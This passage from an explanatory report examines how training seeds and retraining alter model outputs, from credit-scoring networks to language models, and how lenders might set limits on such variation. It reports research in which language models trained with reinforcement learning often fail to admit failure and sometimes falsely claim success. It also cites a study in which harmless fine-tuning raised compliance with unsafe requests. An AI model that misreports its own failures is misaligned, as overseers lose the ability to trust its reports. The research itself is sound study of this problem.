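The best-supported finding is that changing the seed alters credit predictions. The effect is large compared with its standard error, and *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* found that the seed also changes decisions. Small networks trained on the Taiwanese data with different seeds gave conflicting decisions to 5.3% of customers. Doubling the training data changed 5.0% of decisions, and adding about 5% more data changed 2.9%. The 5.3% figure counts any conflict within a set of models, while the other two each compare only two models, so these figures don't show that the seed matters more than new data. The paper also gives an AUC of 0.89 for ordinary networks on all three datasets, which looks implausible for the Taiwanese data, so its exact figures need checking.

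The finding that explanations depend on the seed also still holds, mainly because other experiments, such as those of Brunet and colleagues, support it. The Bank of England intercepts cannot show that explanations vary more than predictions, and the 34% figure for Pay_0 may not measure importance. The claim that models cluster in a crisis is still unproven.

### A better version of the test

A lender could rerun the credit test with the same 144 training runs but learn much more from them:

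1. **Use fewer settings and more seeds.** Six settings that the lender would seriously consider, with 24 seeds each, would give 1,656 pairs that differ only in the seed, compared with 216 in the original grid.
2. **Choose comparable models by AUC or squared error.** The trivial model and logistic regression should be included as baselines, and the cases used for this choice should play no further part in the test.
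3. **Report distances in their original units.** Percentage points of risk can be compared across tests, and so can flip rates and ambiguity at the lender's own decision threshold.
4. **Compare explanations customer by customer.** The baseline should stay the same for every model. Apicella and colleagues compared explanations only when two models had made the same prediction for the same case, which separates a change of reasons from a change of decision. They also used four attribution methods, so their results did not depend on one.
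5. **Calculate errors by leaving out one model at a time.** This treats the 144 models, not the pairs, as the observations.
6. **Resample the records for both types of model.** Logistic regression then faces a change that can actually move its weights.

The stock test needs a larger redesign. It should cover many stocks and several periods of market stress, and use the same trained networks for predictions in calm and turbulent periods. A fixed cut-off, such as a correlation of 0.9, would let the number of links rise and fall with the correlations. To learn about herding between firms, a regulator would have to collect predictions from the firms' own models on a common set of market scenarios, and check whether those models would also buy and sell at the same time.

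## Testing language models

Kumar and colleagues could train 144 credit networks because each one was small. The developer of a large language model can rarely afford a second full training run, and a lender that buys such a model to answer customers' questions cannot retrain it from scratch. Comparing the outputs of language models is also harder than checking whether two credit networks made the same decision about an applicant, because two language models almost never write the same paragraph.

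Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computing. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next word (or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward makes the successful kind more likely. A tester can repeat the cheaper stages, or pretrain much smaller models with the same recipe:

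| What the tester repeats | What it shows about the large model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Whether adapting it again would change its behaviour | Variation from pretraining, because every run starts from the same weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Whether the reward leaves some behaviour to chance | Variation from all earlier stages |
| The rest of a run, from a saved state | Whether behaviour can still change late in training | Anything that earlier training had already settled |
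| Pretraining of small models | Whether the recipe leaves some behaviour to the seed at that size | Whether the same is true of a much larger model |

### Pretraining small models many times

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released ten pretraining runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Between runs they changed only the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, but the models often chose different answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

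kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Each model was compared only with the seed 0 model of the same size, so an unusual seed 0 model would distort every figure for that size. Models this small also get many questions wrong, which allows frequent disagreement.

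Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers in accuracy, and the training error of both had jumped suddenly during pretraining. A developer who can do only one run cannot compare accuracy across seeds, but can still watch for such jumps.

To find out when models from different seeds become alike, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five of the seeds for each size. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next word, and found four phases:

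| Training steps | What happens to models with different seeds |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | They stay similar, because all of them treat every word as about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | They become much more alike as they learn how common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | They move apart as they start to use the context |
| 2,000 to the end | The larger models slowly become more alike again, but the smallest do not |

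In the experiment by van der Wal and colleagues, agreement between models, measured by kappa, reached about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 pretraining steps and then fell. The models' predictions improved almost throughout, so two models can both get better while becoming less alike. A tester who stops pretraining early to save money may measure agreement near its peak.

Larger models trained from different seeds became similar faster than smaller ones did, so tests on small models probably overestimate how much a large model's next-word predictions depend on the seed. But the largest of these models had only 410 million weights, and none had gone through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Predictions also varied much less between seeds for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words, nouns and verbs, which often carry the substance of an answer. For rare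 words, the finished models' predictions differed more than those of untrained models.

Somewhat larger models give mixed results. The 2025 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* covers eight seeds of models with 1.3 billion weights and reports that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies a short first stage of training on artificial data. Across three seeds, the average score over many tasks varied by only 0.5 points, but the estimated effect of that stage on a grammar test changed sign with the seed, ranging from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

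### Fine-tuning with new seeds

Fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat many times. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned two models with ten seeds per task. One was Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3.2 billion weights. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, about 2.3 million in this case. These are some of its results:

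| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Average disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | 96.8% | 0.3 points | 1.7% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 84.0% | 0.6 points | 9.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 72.5% | 1.6 points | 18.9% |
| Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 68.7% | 1.6 points | 14.1% |

On the second task, accuracy hardly moved, yet two models disagreed about almost one pair of sentences in ten.

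The other model, RoBERTa-large, is about a tenth of Llama's size and had all its weights retrained. Its accuracy varied more between seeds on most tasks, but its individual answers were not consistently less stable than Llama's. LoRA may therefore stabilize accuracy without stabilizing individual predictions, although the two setups differ in both model and training method. Some RoBERTa runs also seem to have failed. On one task, accuracy averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 17 points, so the 35% disagreement rate there probably includes models that never learned the task.

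The seed setting may control only some of the randomness in training, so it is worth checking what it covers. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, used the seed to vary the starting weights but not the order of the training data, so it treats its standard deviations as lower bounds. In Han's *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the seed controlled the data order but not the starting values of the added weights, which changed on every run and were not recorded. Those runs varied both the data order and the starting values, as a fragility test should, but nobody can reproduce them exactly.

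Leaving out one source may have little effect on overall performance, though the effect on individual answers may be different. For models with 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of the final training objective was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did.

### Separating sampling noise from training variation

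A language model's answers can vary without retraining, as the earlier comparison of CV shortlists showed. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely word.

Suppose two retrained models each recommend debt advice in half of their answers to a worried borrower. A tester who takes one answer from each will see them disagree half the time, although retraining has changed nothing. Taking several answers from each model solves this:

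effect of retraining = disagreement between answers from different models − average disagreement between answers from the same model

If one model recommends debt advice in 90% of its answers and the other in 50%, two answers from the first model differ on whether to recommend it 18% of the time, and two from the second differ 50% of the time, for an average of 34%. Two answers from different models differ 50% of the time. The 16-point difference is the square of the gap between the models' rates (0.4 × 0.4), so it is zero when the rates match.

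For a rate measured over many questions, the tester can subtract variances:

training variance = variance of the measured rate between models − p(1 − p) ÷ n

Here p is the average rate and n is the number of answers from each model. If every model gets the same questions, this tends to overstate the sampling noise, because some questions nearly always get the same kind of answer. The estimate of the training variance therefore tends to be too low.

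Safety tests need this correction too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary, harmless questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case, so the increase does not depend on the seed.

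The size of the increase is less certain. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across the five seeds. With 440 randomly sampled answers, chance alone gives a standard deviation of up to about 2 points, and five such results typically span 4 or 5 points. The observed 9-point range is about twice that, but it is the widest of many, so on its own it is weak evidence that the seed matters. Results at temperature zero are easier to interpret because sampling cannot cause the differences. Fraser and colleagues also tested single models five times each at a temperature of 0.7, and scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. A tester should therefore measure sampling noise on the retrained models rather than on the originals.

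Before calculating any of these rates, the tester has to label the text, usually with a list of phrases or a second language model acting as a judge. Retraining can change a model's wording without changing its behaviour, and a crude detector will count this as instability. Han used two detectors for the same financial warnings, and their agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 depending on which trained model had written the text. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) also found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of evaluator. Testers should therefore check the labels on a sample of answers from every retrained model.

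### Twenty models that differ in admitting failure

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model that fails at a task admits it. Anyone who supervises a model depends on this behaviour, but tests of task success do not measure it.

Their main task was Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program can check the answer exactly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 865 correct solutions and 135 reports of failure. Then they trained it for 300 steps with reinforcement learning. At each step, the model made eight attempts at each of four problems, and training made the more successful attempts more likely. The reward depended on success at the task, not on whether a failed answer admitted the failure.

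Feng and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning 20 times from the same starting model, with a new seed each time, and collected 480 answers from each resulting model. Task success ranged from 34% to 49%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The admission rate, the share of failed attempts in which the model acknowledged the failure, ranged from 26% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. Across the 20 models, task success did not predict the admission rate.

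Sampling noise explains almost none of this spread. Each model produced about 280 failed answers, so chance contributes a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, and subtracting its variance only lowers the overall standard deviation from 18.5 to 18.3 points. Differences in wording explain more, because the main detector searches for specific phrases such as "unable to find". Combining it with broader detectors reduced the standard deviation to 11.3 points.

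The choice of problems could also have distorted the result, because the starting model had failed on all 20 test problems and admitted it. However, admission rates also varied widely, from 12% to 88%, on 80 other problems.

Depending on the training run, between 9% and 28% of failed answers included a false claim of success. Others ended without comment.

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, another task (finding the shortest path through a grid) and another training algorithm, PPO:

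| Setting | Runs | Task success | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 46–61% | 0–99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown with PPO | 8 | 23–26% | 67–81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 15–56% | 0–77% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

The two largest models are weaker evidence because their task success also varied widely, which means many of their runs would not belong to the same comparable set. The 32-billion-weight model received an instruction in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on failure reports, so its results do not show the effect of size alone. Its admission rates also depend heavily on the detector, since a correction based on reading the answers puts them between 17% and 100%. Small trials with two other model families, Gemma and Phi,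 did not show the same large spread, so the instability is not universal.

### Rounding errors and saved states

The seed did not have to change for the models to differ. Each training step used 32 answers, which a graphics chip can process all at once or in smaller groups. In exact arithmetic, every grouping gives the same update to the weights, and only the rounding differs. Feng and colleagues trained one model with each of six group sizes and the same seed:

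| Answers processed at a time | Task success | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 19% |
| 2 | 35% | 52% |
| 4 | 44% | 84% |
| 8 | 41% | 79% |
| 16 | 37% | 85% |
| 32 | 33% | 64% |

Five repeats of one configuration gave identical results, so uncontrolled randomness cannot explain the differences in the table. But each row is a single run, and another seed might give a different order, so the table does not show that small groups make a model hide its failures. Changing the type of graphics chip had an equally large effect, with admission rates of 79% on one type and 20% on another. The chip can affect a model's answers even after training. At temperature zero, only 48% of one set of answers were identical on two types of chip.

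Feng and colleagues also saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and finished the run ten times from there. The order of the problems stayed the same, and only the random choices in the model's later answers changed. The ten final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

That was the widest result of eight such tests, four of which tracked a codeword instead of admissions. The median standard deviation across the eight was 10 points, compared with 18.5 for the 20 complete retrainings. Finishing a run several times from a saved state can therefore reveal instability with less compute than complete retraining, but it will usually understate the total. The ranking of the 20 models at step 150 hardly predicted their ranking at step 300, so a tester cannot pick out the good runs halfway through.

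### Behaviours that training specifies only weakly

Feng and colleagues helped explain why admissions vary so much by adding a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question.", to a random half of the fine-tuning examples. Nothing in the prompt indicated when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the phrase ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 models.

They then ended every prompt with either "Marker: A" or "Marker: B" and included the phrase in the examples only after A. This time, 19 of the 20 models followed the rule perfectly at step 300, and the other followed it more than 99% of the time. The reward ignored the phrase in both experiments, so the difference came from how clearly the examples specified when to use it.

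The idea of underspecification from the earlier case studies also applies to what a model writes. A lender can use this idea to decide what to test first. If training rewards only correct answers about loan terms, whether the model suggests a human adviser or admits uncertainty may depend on the training run.

Part of the variation in how often models admitted failure arose at the point where a failure report would begin. In the fine-tuning examples, each report started a new paragraph. When Feng and colleagues inserted a paragraph break after a failed attempt, the standard deviation between models fell from 15.6 to 6.9 points, even though they supplied none of the report's words. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not make the models any more alike. The method depends on this answer format, and it does not show whether a model that failed to report its error had detected it.

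### A penalty that reduces the spread

Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. For each word (or part of a word) in an answer, they compared the probability under the starting model with the probability under the model in training:

penalty = ratio − ln(ratio) − 1, where ratio = starting model's probability ÷ current model's probability

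The penalty is zero if the probability has not changed and 0.31 if it has halved. It was multiplied by 0.04 and applied only to answers that were wrong but in the right format, so it did not limit changes to the model's successful answers.

| Setting | Standard deviation of admission rate, no penalty | With penalty | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, Countdown | 18.9 points | 8.9 points | −6.0 points |
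| 1.5B model, shortest path | 34.9 points | About 10 points | −8.3 points |
| 7B model, Countdown | 28.1 points | 9.0 points | +6.9 points |

The spread fell in all three settings, but task success also fell for the smaller model. The gain for the larger model comes from a single task and does not show that the penalty has no downside at that size.

Some of the reduction on Countdown comes from the penalised models learning more slowly. The 1.5B models trained without the penalty had about the same average task success at step 150 as the penalised models had at step 300, and the standard deviation of their admission rates was then 13.9 points. Slower learning could therefore account for about half of the fall from 18.9 to 8.9 points.

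The penalty tends to preserve whatever the starting model does, so that model must already behave well. In the 7B runs, the average admission rate rose from 32% to 80%, and false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures. In the 1.5B runs, false claims stayed at 18%. Training can only reward answers the model produces, so rewarding admissions directly can also work, but only while the model still makes some.

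A small spread between runs is not enough by itself. When Feng and colleagues continued three of the unpenalised 1.5B runs to step 600, the admission rates became almost equal because all three fell to 4% or less. Their broadest detector still found admissions in 10% to 22% of failures.

### When the seed matters more than the recipe

Developers often compare two recipes by training one model with each. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, worked this way for weeks while fine-tuning a model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. They tried several training datasets before they finally retrained one configuration with different seeds:

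| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than any measured effect of changing the data or recipe, and it invalidated five conclusions already written down. The ordinary margin of error for the 1,000 test questions was only about 3.4 points either way, because it excludes variation between training runs.

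Three runs are too few to show how often a result as bad as seed 43 occurs. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but under the interval given earlier for small numbers of runs, the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. The low-scoring model may also have lost some points because of its answer format, since it left out the requested final line four times as often as the next worst model. One difference between recipes, of 6.9 points, held up. It is smaller than the range between seeds, but it is based on 15 separately trained models.

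In this study, the seed changed accuracy but not the language of the reasoning, while in the Countdown experiments it changed admissions much more than task success. These results are compatible because in each case the stable property was the one training targeted directly. The examples showed the 35B model how to reason in Greek, and the reward in Countdown depended on reaching the target.

The same problem appears in very small models. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 151 million weights. Three seeds of one recipe scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 on helpfulness, a spread almost as wide as that of the model's last 14 versions across every recipe, which scored from 75 to 82. Choosing the seed with the best helpfulness score would have meant releasing the one that failed the most checks in a test of the model's identity, with 59 failures against 46 and 30 for the other two.

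Repeating each training recipe a few times can reveal a real difference between recipes, but three runs of each are barely enough. Han fine-tuned a Korean model with 27 billion weights on either short, rewritten answers or the original long ones, using three seeds for each. He tested how often the models answered questions that the text didn't give enough information to settle. All three models trained on the rewritten answers did so more often than the original model, and all three trained on the long answers did so less often. If the recipe made no difference, all three scores in one group would still be higher than all three in the other one time in ten.

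### What developers report

Published results for large models often come from one run per configuration. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* attributes its single runs to the cost of computing and checks one configuration with two more seeds.

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Comparing configurations of one model cannot show what another training run would have produced.

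To judge whether a safety result would hold after retraining, a reader needs to know how many times the developer ran each stage, what changed between runs and how much the result varied. A lender should repeat its own tests whenever the supplier replaces the model, because a new version with the same benchmark scores may no longer report its failures.

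## Setting the acceptable level of variation

After measuring how much its models vary, a lender has to decide whether the variation is small enough to release one. Kumar and colleagues advise developers to adopt only models with "acceptably low amounts of variability", but they do not say how much is acceptable. They also suggest that regulators ask firms whether their risk management covers fragility, but they give no figure there either.

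Some researchers deliberately don't specify an acceptable level of variation. Miller and Blume give hospitals a checklist covering how far a patient's predicted risk moves between retrainings, how often the classification changes, whether some groups are less stable, and which modelling choices cause the instability. They expect the right balance between consistency and flexibility to depend on the task, with consistency mattering more in routine screening and flexibility perhaps mattering more in hard cases. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh and colleagues define multiplicity with thresholds for how close two models' performance must be and how large a difference in their behaviour counts, but let the user choose the values.

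A lender should first check whether a regulator or an industry standard sets a limit for its kind of model. If none applies, the lender can set its own based on the consequences of a changed decision, a comparison with another source of variation, or the number of cases its staff can review.

### Counting the people affected

A percentage is easier to judge as a number of people. If a lender has 10,000 applicants a year and two retrained models disagree on 3% of them on average, retraining would change about 300 decisions a year.

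These 300 changes do not add to the total number of errors. If the models are equally accurate, each is right about 150 of the 300 people. The lender therefore cannot derive a limit by comparing error counts. It has to ask what a changed decision does to the person concerned, and how many such changes it could defend:

largest acceptable disagreement rate = tolerated number of harmful changes ÷ (number of applicants × share of changes that are harmful)

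Suppose the lender worries most about refusing people who would have repaid. If both models approve the same number of applicants, the released model refuses 150 of the 300 people they disagree on, and the other model would have approved those 150. If 80% of the 150 would have repaid, then 120 of the 300 disagreements, or 40%, are harmful refusals. A lender that will accept at most 40 such refusals a year among 10,000 applicants needs a disagreement rate of no more than 40 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4) = 1%. The lender has to estimate the 80%, because it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

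This method makes the lender state what share of applicants it is willing to subject to decisions that change when the model is retrained. Its weakness is that this limit is a judgement. The limit should be lower for a mortgage than for a small overdraft, and lower when an applicant cannot easily appeal. A lender with a million applicants should also state the limit as a number of people, because 1% of them is 10,000.

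Unstable predictions cause harm beyond wrongful refusals. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* that people with unstable predictions, unlike those with stable ones, cannot learn from past outcomes which applications are worth their effort.

If a loan officer makes the final decision, some changes in the model's output will not affect the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a way to measure how many changes do. The researchers randomly assigned which of two equally accurate models' scores a college admissions reviewer saw, to test whether the choice of model affected admissions decisions. A lender could do the same with its loan officers. If only 60% of changed recommendations led to changed decisions, 300 disagreements between models would change the decision for about 180 applicants.

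### Comparing the variation with a yardstick

A simpler model is a natural benchmark. Kumar and colleagues suggest that regulators ask firms whether they tried simpler, more stable models. Miller and Blume argue that when a simpler model performs about as well, a flexible model's extra instability may be hard to justify. The lender could then require the network to vary no more than the simpler model does.

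If the network is more accurate, the lender has to weigh accuracy against stability. Suppose the network makes 100 fewer errors per 10,000 applicants than logistic regression, but 300 decisions would change after retraining instead of 100. No formula determines how many unstable decisions are acceptable for each error avoided, but the lender can at least write down its own limit before it knows the results.

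The comparison has to include resampled training data. A logistic regression with directly calculated weights does not vary with the random seed, so if it is the baseline, a test that changes only seeds would set a limit of zero, which any network would fail. In Miller and Blume's simulation with 5,000 training cases, new data moved the larger network's scores near the threshold almost twice as far as the regression's, so a limit of one and a half times the regression's variation would have ruled the network out. The two models must also be about equally accurate, because a model that approves everyone makes the same decisions each time it is retrained.

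The rate of disagreement between human experts is a looser standard. The lender gives several loan officers the same applications to decide independently, then calculates the average disagreement rate between pairs of officers. If officers disagree on 12% of applicants and retrained models disagree on 3%, replacing the officers with a model would make decisions depend less on luck.

That comparison is useful for deciding whether to automate, but it can make too much variation seem acceptable, because human inconsistency is itself a fault that organisations try to correct. *(De)Noise* (2024) tested methods of making people's decisions more consistent, and every method that significantly improved both accuracy and consistency relied on help from an algorithm. The officers in the comparison should therefore not see the model's scores, which could make them agree more with each other. The comparison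 also leaves out that an officer who refuses someone can usually give a reason that a colleague can question.

The third yardstick is the variation that comes from resampling the data. Any lender with limited records will have some of this variation, so removing a much smaller effect of the seed gains little. Suppose an applicant's score has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across different sets of training records and 2 points across seeds. If the two effects are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.5 points, and removing the seed's effect entirely would reduce it by only about half a point.

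Used alone, this ratio can favor a less stable pipeline. In Miller and Blume's simulation, the larger network would pass a 50% limit when trained on 500 cases (28%) and fail it when trained on 5,000 (60%), although new data and new seeds both changed its scores less with 5,000 cases. It passes with 500 cases only because its scores then depend so heavily on the training data. A lender that uses this ratio also needs a limit on total variation.

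### Fitting the limit to the review capacity

A lender can also start from the number of contested cases its staff can handle. Suppose its loan officers have time to review 500 of the 10,000 applications, or 5%. The lender runs 100 comparable models on a pilot set of 10,000 past applicants and gets these conflict ratios:

| Conflict ratio | Applicants | Applicants with this ratio or a higher one | Expected changes after retraining |
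|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.40 | 110 | 190 | 53 |
| 0.30 | 130 | 320 | 55 |
| 0.20 | 180 | 500 | 58 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 800 | 55 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 1,100 | 29 |
| 0.02 | 250 | 1,350 | 10 |
| 0 | 8,650 | 10,000 | 0 |

The last column is the number of applicants multiplied by their flip rate, and it adds up to the 300 changed decisions. Exactly 500 applicants have a conflict ratio above 0.10, so the lender sets δ at 0.10 and sends those applicants to a loan officer. They account for 206 of the 300 expected changes. Retraining would change about 94 decisions, or 1%, among the 9,500 applicants that the model still decides on.

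The officers may disagree with each other about the 500, but unlike the model, they can ask for another payslip or a missing document.

Aiming for exactly 500 contested cases leaves no margin. Even if the share of contested cases stays at 5%, the number in a new batch of 10,000 will vary with a standard deviation of about 22, so about half of batches will exceed the officers' capacity. An expected number of about 465 would keep 95% of batches within capacity.

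A lender's obligations to applicants don't depend on how many cases it can review. If it set δ by review capacity alone, dismissing half its loan officers would force it to raise δ, although nothing about the applicants had changed. The lender therefore needs a ceiling on δ based on the consequences of the decision. It might rule, for example, that the model never decides alone when more than 20% of comparable models disagree with it. If more cases exceed that ceiling than the officers can review, the lender has to hire reviewers or improve the model.

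### Two limits, both fixed before the results

In this example, δ is the cut-off that determines which individual cases get a human review. The lender also needs a limit for the whole model, such as an average disagreement rate of at most 3% and an ambiguity of at most 5% at δ = 0.10. If the model exceeds this limit, the lender does not release it as it stands.

Both limits are needed. A model can pass the whole-model limit with an average of 3% while 80 people receive a decision that is close to a coin toss. A case cut-off protects those 80, but on its own it would let a lender release a model so unstable that half its applicants needed review. A model can also meet one part of the whole-model limit and fail the other. If the 300 expected changes came from about 600 applicants on whom the models split evenly, the average would still be 3%, but the ambiguity would be 6% and the model would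 fail.

The limits should also apply to each group of applicants separately. If 200 of the 500 contested cases come from a group with only 1,000 applicants, the overall ambiguity is 5%, but it is 20% in that group and 3.3% among everyone else. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues argue that greater arbitrariness for a legally protected group can count as discrimination in hiring under Canadian law. Training a model to treat groups more equally can increase predictive multiplicity, according to *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023), so a lender that does this should set these group limits and its fairness target together.

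A developer who sets the limits after seeing the results can make almost any model pass. If too many applicants exceed δ = 0.10, raising δ to 0.30 reduces the number without changing any predictions. Testing many pipelines against a fixed limit has a similar effect. Suppose the limit is 3%, ten pipelines all have a true disagreement rate of 3.2%, and the test measures each with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Each pipeline has about a 25% chance of measuring below the limit, so the chance that at least one passes is about 94%.

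The capacity method seems to break this rule, since the lender needs results to choose δ. Separating the pilot from the test solves the problem:

1. Write down the whole-model limit and the ceiling on δ.
2. Run a pilot and choose a δ, no higher than the ceiling, that fits the review capacity.
3. Fix δ, then run the real test with newly trained models and applicants who were not in the pilot.

The lender should also decide in advance how to treat measurement error. If 20 models give an average disagreement rate of 2.6% with a standard error of 0.3 points, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 2.6 + 1.7 × 0.3 = 3.1%. This is above the 3% limit, so a cautious lender would train more models before counting the result as a pass.

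### Whether the models that nobody released matter

All these limits assume that an applicant has some reason to care what a model from another training run would have decided, which is open to dispute. The lender releases one model, which applies the same rule to everyone, so two people with identical applications get identical decisions. On this view, the decisions of the other 99 models are irrelevant because the lender never uses them.

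In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended a version of this view. They argue that a trained model follows a rule, so its decisions are not arbitrary in the sense of being unconstrained. The decisions can still be arbitrary in the sense of being unreasonable, if a lender's method serves the lender's aims badly. But Creel and Hellman deny that this wrongs the applicant, because a lender has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profit efficiently. They make exceptions, for instance when a lender has promised to use certain criteria or acts for a bad reason such as the applicant's race.

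They give a similar answer to the demand to treat like cases alike. The model meets this demand if it only requires applying one rule consistently. If it requires treating people who are equally likely to repay in the same way, a model that approves Anna and refuses Ben fails when both would repay. But this amounts to saying that the lender could have used a more accurate model, which is impossible when all the comparable models are equally accurate.

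The opposing view starts from the same fact but holds that if an equally accurate model would have approved Ben, accuracy cannot explain why the lender refused him. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, see the choice among such models as both an opportunity to treat people better and a problem for justifying decisions. Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), compares the least stable predictions to coin flips, since their outcome depends on the seed. *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* takes the strictest position, that predictions should not be arbitrary and can count as arbitrary if a small change to the training data or the model changes the decision for some people.

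A loan decision that depends on the seed differs from an open lottery for school places, which people accept as fair because everyone has the same chance. The lender tells Ben that his savings were too low, although half of its equally good models would have approved him with the same savings. Ben also gets only one chance, because the released model will refuse him again if he applies next month with the same details.

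Most people seem unconvinced by the defence that the released model is fixed. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a survey in which respondents strongly opposed using a single good model and ignoring the others, and opposed choosing the outcome at random just as strongly. They thought multiplicity made the distribution of outcomes less fair, but not the procedure. A survey cannot settle what lenders owe applicants, but this one suggests that many applicants would be dissatisfied with either approach.

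The defence is much stronger for some applicants than for others. If 98 of 100 comparable models refuse someone, the lender can give as a reason that nearly every model it might reasonably have used agrees, even though the models share the same data and may share the same mistake. If only 50 refuse, the lender has no similar reason to give. The dispute therefore matters mainly when the conflict ratio is large, which favours setting a cut-off for individual cases over requiring that no decision ever change.

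### Why every lender agreeing can be worse

Creel and Hellman think arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when many organisations rely on the same system, which they call an algorithmic leviathan. A person whom one lender refuses for no good reason can go to another, unless that lender uses the same model. Such wide use exists in hiring, where more than a third of the 100 largest American companies use the recruitment firm HireVue, according to Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues.

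Suppose an applicant tries five lenders. The table gives the chance that all five refuse, depending on the share of comparable models that would refuse this applicant:

| Share of models that refuse | Each lender trains its own model | All five share one trained model | Each lender follows the majority of many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 30% | 0% |
| 70% | 17% | 70% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

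In the first column of results, the lenders' models differ only by chance, so the probability that all five refuse the second applicant is 0.7 to the power of five, or 17%. If the lenders share one model, it rises to 70%. If each lender instead removes the effect of chance by following the majority of many similar models, all five are certain to refuse the applicant, yet each would easily pass a fragility test.

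Gur-Arieh and Lee describe the dilemma in the title of their paper, "Consistently arbitrary or arbitrarily consistent", which Ganesh and colleagues cite in *Data as a Lever*. Lenders can make similar decisions even without a common supplier. *Systemizing Multiplicity* attributes part of the similarity to conventional choices, such as popular architectures and default settings that developers adopt without checking whether they suit the task.

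*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm across a whole field raises the risk of systemic exclusion. It also finds that some considerations about people's agency favour a single algorithm, while others favour a variety.

Whether exclusion rises depends partly on what the organisations are handing out. If five employers have one job each and ten people apply for all of them, five people will be left without one whether or not the employers share a model. Sharing affects who misses out, and it may be the same people every time. Lenders, however, can all refuse the same person and lend less. The table above describes the lending case, so exclusion is a stronger worry for loans than for a fixed number of jobs.

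Each lender can set a strict limit on its own variation while decisions still vary between lenders, but only if the lenders use different data or weigh the evidence differently. No single lender can check whether decisions vary in this way, so a regulator, or a supplier with many clients, would have to count how many applicants are refused by every lender.

### When there are only so many loans

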